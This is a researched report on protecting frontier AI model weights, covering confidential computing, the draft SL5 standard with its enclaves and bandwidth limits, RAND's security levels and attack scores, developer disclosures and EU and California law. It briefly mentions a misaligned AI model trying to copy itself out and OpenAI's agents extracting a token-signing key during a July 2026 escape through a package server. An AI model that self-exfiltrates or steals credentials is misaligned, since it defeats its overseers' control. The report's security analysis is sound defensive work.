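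Confidential mode also makes debugging harder. It disables the tools engineers normally use to time a GPU's work, because the timings could leak secrets. Asad and Grunseid had to turn on the GPU's debug mode to trace individual commands. A sensible policy would forbid debug mode on a machine with real weights. The overhead was also difficult to measure. One early test gave 16% for a workload whose true overhead was 2%, because earlier programs had left the GPU in a faulty state and nobody had restarted it.

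Engineers can investigate many problems with protection turned off, on a separate cluster that trains a small or worthless model. But some faults appear only at full scale or only in confidential mode, and engineers have to debug those with fewer tools.

### A disconnected network with weight enclaves

Thiergart and colleagues deal with this conflict by separating most research from the weights. Their draft standard, version 0.1 of March 2026, comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that includes security staff from AI companies. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. The draft covers only what takes years to prepare, such as buildings and chips.

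An SL5 network would have no connection to any outside network. Outside data first goes to a separate staging area for screening, because it could contain text or code meant to corrupt a model. The network can include several buildings if encrypted links connect them. Each link needs at least two encryption devices in series, from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one supplier's device doesn't expose the traffic.

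The weight enclaves are inside this network, and training has to take place in one of them. The enclaves run only tested and signed code, so researchers can't write or edit code there interactively. Researchers can try out new code quickly in the rest of the network, where experiments written by AI models run in confined machines without access to the weights.

This means the developer has to review only the experiments that are worth running on the real model. It doesn't remove the approval problem, because a new training method eventually has to run there. In *Security*, a talk about the task force's work, Thiergart (2025) called for a radically simpler set of training software and asked how the industry could build it within one to two years.

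An SL5 network also can't serve the public over the internet. Thiergart and colleagues have in mind a company close to automating its own AI research, which would gain more from using the model internally than from selling access to it. A company that depends on selling access to its best model would have to keep that model outside the network or lose a lot of income.

### How much the bandwidth limit delays a thief

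The draft requires hardware to limit how fast data can leave a weight enclave, but lets each developer set the limit. At 1 gigabit a second, a thief could copy out the hypothetical developer's two terabytes of weights in 4.4 hours, before the night shift ends. At 1 megabit a second, it would take 185 days, or about 18 days if the thief needed only a tenth of the data.

Stealing weights during training is also harder because they change at every step. Pieces copied over several months would come from many different versions and might not work together. A thief would do better to copy one checkpoint, so the limit also has to cover the machines that store checkpoints.

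A bandwidth limit does little to protect small secrets. Thiergart pointed out in a talk that the ideas behind a model can be just a few lines of code, which would pass through a 1-megabit connection almost instantly. The developer has to rely on vetting, monitoring and restrictions on who knows what to protect those ideas. Thiergart also warned that the strict separation of knowledge common in US government programmes would reduce AI companies' productivity too much.

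### Training at more than one site

The bandwidth limit that delays a thief also prevents the developer from training one model across two sites. Each weight enclave must be in a single building, and no network may connect two enclaves directly. Two sites exchanging 2 terabytes of gradients at 1 megabit a second would take 185 days to complete one exchange, and ordinary training requires one every few seconds.

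Larger transfers have to travel on encrypted drives. The main problem is the delay, since a courier who carries 2 terabytes for eight hours still delivers an average of 556 megabits a second. As a speculative example, Thiergart and colleagues suggest that sites could train separately with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its own attempts, and combine their gradients once a day. If each step took 14 seconds, as in Asad and Grunseid's test, each site would run about 6,200 steps between exchanges, and the copies of the model could diverge widely.

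Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether two or more encryption devices in series could protect a long-distance link against a capable state. If they could, a future version of the draft might allow faster connections. But a faster link would also let an attacker inside the enclave send data out faster, unless the other end were equally well protected. For now, a developer that plans to spread one training run across several sites would have to change its plans or its training methods to follow the draft.

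### What current accelerators lack

Thiergart and colleagues want the accelerator to protect itself even if the whole host is compromised, by storing its own keys, controlling which memory the host can access and running only signed code.

Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs depend on the processor's trusted execution environment (TEE) for memory isolation and code verification, so an attacker who defeats that TEE can undermine the GPU's protection too. Laboratory attacks on AMD and Intel processors make this a practical concern. The TEE also contains an operating system and the GPU's driver, and a flaw in either could let an attacker control the commands sent to the GPU.

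Current accelerators also have no mechanism to stop the composition attack described earlier, in which an attacker combines approved operations to export the weights. This attack is harder to prevent during training than during inference, because training needs operations that copy weights, move them between GPUs and save them to storage.

### Ascend-CC

Thiergart and colleagues consider Ascend-CC promising. With this 2024 research design for Huawei's Ascend accelerators, the developer does not have to trust the processor. The accelerator controls access to its own memory, and its firmware checks the sequence of tasks.

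In a system built to the draft's rules, the accelerator would receive the weights encrypted and block the host's access to the relevant memory before decrypting them. It would then run the approved tasks and encrypt the results before restoring the host's access. For example, the approved sequence might be to load a block of weights, multiply it by the input and send out the product. A compromised host might instruct the accelerator to load the block and send it out directly. Both operations would have valid signatures, but the firmware would reject the request because the multiplication is missing.

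The sequence check could still let an attacker learn the weights if an approved sequence multiplies them by an input the attacker chooses. If the input is a 1 followed by zeros, for example, the product is the first column of the weights. The developer would have to make sure no approved sequence returns such intermediate results to the host. Researchers would also need approval for each new sequence, which brings back the problem of frequent code changes.

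Ascend-CC's protections have to be in the accelerator's hardware and firmware, so a developer that uses Nvidia's GPUs can't add them itself. Thiergart and colleagues advise developers to approach chip makers while a new chip is still being designed, since security features take years to develop. A developer could instead combine operations into larger programs and verify those, which doesn't need the chip maker's help but requires the developer to write and check more software.

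### Secure weight modules

A more ambitious proposal is the secure weight module, a tamper-resistant device built to hold weights. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the ten most important areas for AI security work, as something the field still has to design and build. The module resembles the sealed inference devices that RAND proposed.

Such a module would address physical attacks that vendors of ordinary TEEs exclude from their threat models. It could erase its keys when sensors detect an attempt to open it. The protection would also have to cover the computing cores, because sealing the key store would do little if an attacker could read the weights next to it.

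False alarms would seriously disrupt a training cluster. If each of 16,000 GPUs were in its own module and each module erased its keys by mistake once every 1,000 days, the cluster would lose 16 modules a day. That is eight times the rate of server failures in the restart example, and every loss would stop the run. Technicians also couldn't open a module to replace a faulty part without destroying its keys.

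The modules are better suited to running a finished model than to training one. A module used for inference needs to accept prompts and return text, while one used for training also has to accept new data, change its weights, save checkpoints and exchange gradients with thousands of other modules at full speed. Each of these added functions is another possible way to get the weights out, which the designers would have to block without slowing the exchange.

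## What experts recommend and what developers report

Developers can't build every protection at once, so they have to decide which attackers to plan for and which controls to add first. Much of the public discussion of these choices uses the scale from RAND's 2024 study of model weights.

### How RAND built its scale

RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of whom worked at frontier AI companies, including eight senior security staff. The others were six national security officials, six people from the security industry, four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier organisations, and two insider-threat specialists.

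RAND sorted attackers into five classes by skill, staff, time and money. It also listed 38 attacks, most of which attackers had already used against real systems. Experts estimated how feasible each attack was for each class, and revised their estimates in later rounds and workshops. RAND then drew up a set of controls for each security level, from SL1 to SL5.

| Level | Operation it should stop | Some of the access controls it adds |
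|---|---|---|
| SL1 | One person with some expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor authentication; access logs |
| SL2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Hardware security keys for sensitive operations; encryption keys in a key management system |
| SL3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider | Approval by several people; interfaces that make the weights harder to copy |
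| SL4 | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with a state's resources | Confidential computing "when available"; hardware limits on output |
| SL5 | 1,000 specialists, years, up to $1 billion, with a state's resources | A completely isolated network; keys that nobody can recover |

Each level includes all the controls of the levels below it. The classes describe operations, and one state can run several kinds. RAND estimates that the most capable states can each carry out more than 100 SL4 operations a year but reserve SL5 operations for a handful of top priorities. The level a developer needs therefore depends partly on how much states want its model.

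The SL5 rule on keys forbids any alternative way to retrieve them. This removes the recovery methods that attackers exploit, but a developer that loses such a key also loses whatever was encrypted with it.

### The odds of a successful credential attack

The experts' scores run from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means that a single operation has up to a 20% chance of success, and each further point adds 20 percentage points, so 5 means more than 80%. The imagined target is an average technology company with SL1 protections. These are the scores for attacks on credentials and on the access system itself:

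| Attack | Amateur | Professional | Crime group or insider | Standard state operation | Top-priority state operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceiving staff | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Guessing or cracking passwords | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Using exposed credentials | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Expanding access after a break-in | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Flaws in encryption or authentication | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
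| Deliberate back doors in the access system | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Flaws in the access system's code | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Obtaining a secret that undermines a protocol | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

An amateur has a 40–60% chance of succeeding with exposed credentials, but at most a 20% chance with any attack on the access system itself. The theft of a token-signing key, as in the Microsoft intrusion, best fits the last row of the table, where a standard state operation has a 20–40% chance of succeeding.

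RAND counts an attack as a success if it brings the attacker closer to getting the weights, even if the attacker doesn't get them. If a theft takes three such steps, each with an independent 70% chance of success, the whole operation succeeds about 34% of the time. But an attacker can try again, and five independent attempts with a 30% chance each give about an 83% chance of at least one success.

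The scores are judgements, and most experts commented on fewer than half of the attacks. RAND combined numbers, ranges and remarks into a rough central estimate, and discarded any claim that an attack was infeasible when known cases showed otherwise. The experts largely agreed about ordinary digital attacks but disagreed much more about physical break-ins, supply chains, human spies and especially side channels.

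Some scores may also be out of date. In 2024 the experts gave crime groups a score of 1 for defeating physical hardware security. Researchers have since extracted attestation keys with less than $1,000 of equipment, which is within RAND's budget for an amateur. The lower price removes one reason for the low score, but it doesn't by itself justify a higher one, because an attacker would still need the researchers' skill and a way to reach the server.

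RAND warns that its estimates may be too low overall. Many of the national security experts said the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

### Deciding where a control belongs

RAND starts by assigning each control to the lowest security level (SL) whose attackers score above 1 for the attack it addresses. Even amateurs score 3 for using exposed credentials, so protection against that attack starts at SL1. Crime groups are the least capable attackers who score above 1 for obtaining a secret that undermines a protocol, which points to SL3. Only state operations score above 1 for side-channel attacks, which points to SL4.

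The researchers then adjusted the lists in further discussions, partly because controls interact and any one of them may fail. SL3 requires two independent layers of security, SL4 four and SL5 eight. The experts agreed more about which controls to include than about which matter most, so the levels don't rank controls by importance.

Experts disagreed about the top two security levels. Some thought SL3's controls would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about whether to cut the number of people with access to the weights, for example to the low tens. Some insisted on it, and others considered it unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified.

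The experts overwhelmingly supported two recommendations. One was a modern, well-run security infrastructure, which lets a company see and control what happens on its systems. The other was confidential computing, which runs a model inside trusted execution environments (TEEs). The experts considered it feasible in the near term, although it wasn't ready for production in mid-2024.

### The 2026 priority list

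Two years later, confidential computing was still a high priority. In July 2026, Gekker and colleagues from the security company Irregular, RAND and other organisations ranked it the fourth most important area for AI security work and secure weight modules the eighth.

The group invited 30 people to initial interviews, and five took part. Fourteen experts from industry, government and civil society then attended a workshop and rated the importance of each proposed project from 1 to 5. Seven more estimated how much effort each project would take. The researchers also searched public sources for existing work.

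The importance ranking is sensitive to individual votes. The researchers converted the five ratings to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, so changing one rating from 4 to 5 adds 90 points. With 14 participants, that raises the average by 6.4 points, or by more if some gave no score. Confidential computing ranked fourth with an average of 42.7 and the weight module eighth with 35.5, so one vote could account for most of the difference. But participants disagreed unusually little about confidential computing, which makes its high rating more convincing.

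Neither project reached the top ten for cost-effectiveness, which the group calculated as:

cost-effectiveness = average importance / (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

Confidential computing scored 0.02 and the weight module 0.03. The top project, a public collection of AI security resources, scored 2.29, although its importance was only 8.75.

The formula estimates what one more project would add, assuming that all the projects in an area share the benefit equally. A project with an importance of 40 and an effort score of 4 scores 10 if nobody else is working on the problem and 1 if nine others are. A low score is therefore a reason to hesitate before starting another project in a crowded or difficult area. Even with a low score, confidential computing could still be worth the money to a developer once the technology works.

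Gekker and colleagues disclose several conflicts of interest. Three authors work for Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, and two of them co-founded the company and own shares in it. Irregular sells security tests and audits to AI developers, and the agenda recommends more of both. Its staff also helped design the interviews and the workshop. Another author co-founded a company that makes tools for monitoring AI agents. RAND had independent reviewers check the paper and told them about these interests. The conflicts bear more directly on the recommendations for audits and testing than on those for confidential computing, although Pattern Labs co-wrote the design guide for confidential inference with Anthropic.

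The main expert sources also involve some of the same people. Sella Nevo of RAND and Dan Lahav of Irregular co-wrote both the 2024 study and the 2026 agenda. Vijay Bolina, formerly Google DeepMind's security chief, was one of the experts RAND consulted, co-wrote the agenda and is acknowledged in the draft SL5 standard. Agreement among these documents is therefore weaker support for a recommendation than agreement among separate groups of experts would be.

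### The attacker behind the SL5 draft

Thiergart and colleagues assume an attacker in RAND's highest class, whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge. This attacker can attack the network, recruit insiders, compromise suppliers, enter buildings and exploit side channels.

The draft also covers threats other than theft, including attackers who poison the data that goes into a model, sabotage research or collect the model's outputs to imitate it. Thiergart and colleagues count a misaligned AI model that tries to copy itself out as another kind of insider, but leave specific defences against it to later versions of the draft.

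RAND's experts gave bribery and other human cooperation a score of 5 for a top-priority state operation, so a developer facing one can't assume that both of its approvers are honest. The draft requires two people to authorise critical operations on protected models. It also adds five levels of vetting and monitoring for staff, and requires people with the highest clearance to work in pairs in the most sensitive areas. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without a government's help.

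The draft's acknowledgements list OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer. Both contributed to the draft, but their involvement doesn't commit either company to following it.

### What developers have published

In their own documents, the companies make promises about future models and describe controls already in use. They revise these documents often, so a statement may be accurate only as of its date.

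| Developer and date | Statement | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Two people must authorise access to weights; early limits on outbound bandwidth | Description of practice |
| OpenAI, June 2024 | Several people must approve access to storage that contains sensitive weights; outbound traffic may go only to listed destinations | Description of practice |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Recommended RAND security levels for models with particular dangerous capabilities | Conditional plan |
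| Meta, February 2025 | Only a small number of experts may have access to a model that crosses its highest risk threshold | Conditional commitment |
| xAI, August 2025 | Security is sufficient to stop a motivated non-state attacker from stealing critical model information | Claim about practice, with few details |

When Anthropic introduced stronger protections with its Claude Opus 4 model, it reported more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated attackers not backed by a state. The company didn't publish its bandwidth limit, so outsiders can't tell whether copying a model would take hours or months.

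OpenAI's rule on outbound traffic limits where data may go more strictly, but the listed destinations must also be secure, as the July 2026 escape through a package server showed.

Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of the measures in its plan might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Meta promised protection against theft only as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable.

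Gekker and colleagues report that OpenAI has called for extending trusted computing to AI accelerators and that Google DeepMind's framework specifies confidential computing for its highest-risk models. They also describe joint projects, by OpenAI with Microsoft and by Anthropic with Amazon, to bring confidential computing into production. But they see a substantial gap between demonstrations and production systems. A joint project doesn't show that a company's best model already runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE).

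The documents cover signing keys in much less detail than weights. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that it keeps credentials and other secrets in key management services, which is the SL2 measure on RAND's scale. The description was general, so outsiders couldn't learn from it how every system stored its keys. Two years later, OpenAI's agents extracted the package server's token-signing key.

All the statements in the table come from the companies. Outside reviewers checked parts of OpenAI's account of the July 2026 breach, so there is better evidence about how some of OpenAI's controls failed than about how well most developers' controls work.

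### What the law requires

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act doesn't list the necessary controls, but companies can use a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply.

A company that signs the code has to state which attackers its security should stop, including outsiders without state backing and insiders. These are roughly the attackers in RAND's SL3. For unreleased weights, the code calls for:

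- a register of every device and location that stores them
- multifactor authentication and regular reviews of who has access
- strong encryption, with the keys in secure hardware
- decryption only into temporary memory, for legitimate use
- confidential computing where appropriate
- interfaces that make theft harder, for example by limiting the rate of output

A signatory may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. This accommodates different computer systems, but it also means outsiders can't tell from a signature which controls a company has built. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole code, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta declined to sign, so it must show in another way that it meets the Act's requirements.

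California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised transfer or modification. The law doesn't require any particular control, such as hardware keys or two approvers. Developers may redact the published version to protect trade secrets or their security.

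Neither the Act nor SB 53 sets SL5 as a minimum, so a company could meet its legal duties and still be unable to stop a determined state attacker.

### The case that developers are behind

In a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish, who worked on Anthropic's security team until 2022, guessed that most AI companies were between SL2 and SL3. But he expected the most capable states to make these companies a priority target, which would call for SL5.

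Ladish's main argument was about incentives. He thought a company's desire to protect valuable property might be enough to take it to SL3 or perhaps SL4. He guessed that SL5 could cost about a third of an AI company's budget. A developer that spent that much on security would fall behind competitors that didn't, while a theft could harm people outside the company. He therefore favoured a partnership between companies and government. He acknowledged that his cost estimate was rough, and by then he was viewing the companies' security from the outside.

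Developers had also made progress. Anthropic's security team grew from two part-time people when Ladish worked there to a few dozen by early 2024. In a 2026 report, RAND wrote that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures required at the lower security levels. However, that report concerns the ideas behind models rather than their weights, and RAND's assessment isn't based on an inspection.

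Ladish's guess is more than two years old, and later evidence is mixed. Anthropic's published controls go beyond basic practice, and developers now help write standards for the highest level. But the breaches of 2026 exposed failures in ordinary credential handling, which RAND expects a company to get right long before SL4. There is no public audit of where the five developers fall on the scale, so outsiders can't say with confidence which have reached SL3.

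### Secrecy and the cost to research

Developers have a good reason not to publish every detail of their security. An attacker who knew the exact bandwidth limit could steal the weights slowly enough to stay under it, and one who had a list of approvers would know whom to deceive or bribe. RAND accepts that companies hold information they can't responsibly share, but it sees a danger in leaving the matter entirely to them, because one security team's mistaken view could affect people far beyond the company.

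An independent auditor could examine the details in private and publish only a conclusion. Gekker and colleagues rank methods for such audits seventh in importance, and the methods also score well for cost-effectiveness. This is one of the recommendations Irregular could profit from, so developers and governments would need more than one qualified auditor.

Disruption to research is harder to avoid. Among SL4 and SL5 controls, RAND's experts argued most about those they expected to slow work, hinder collaboration or damage a company's culture. For weights, a narrow interface can ease the conflict between security and research.

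Ideas are harder to protect behind an interface. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) proposes five levels of protection for the techniques that improve AI systems. Some of these techniques can leak in a short conversation. The paper's main remedy is to divide knowledge so that fewer people hold a complete idea. At the two highest levels, a company might need isolated facilities and limits on remote work, travel and communication. Researchers who now discuss problems freely across teams would have to work much more separately, and some might leave for a competitor with fewer rules.
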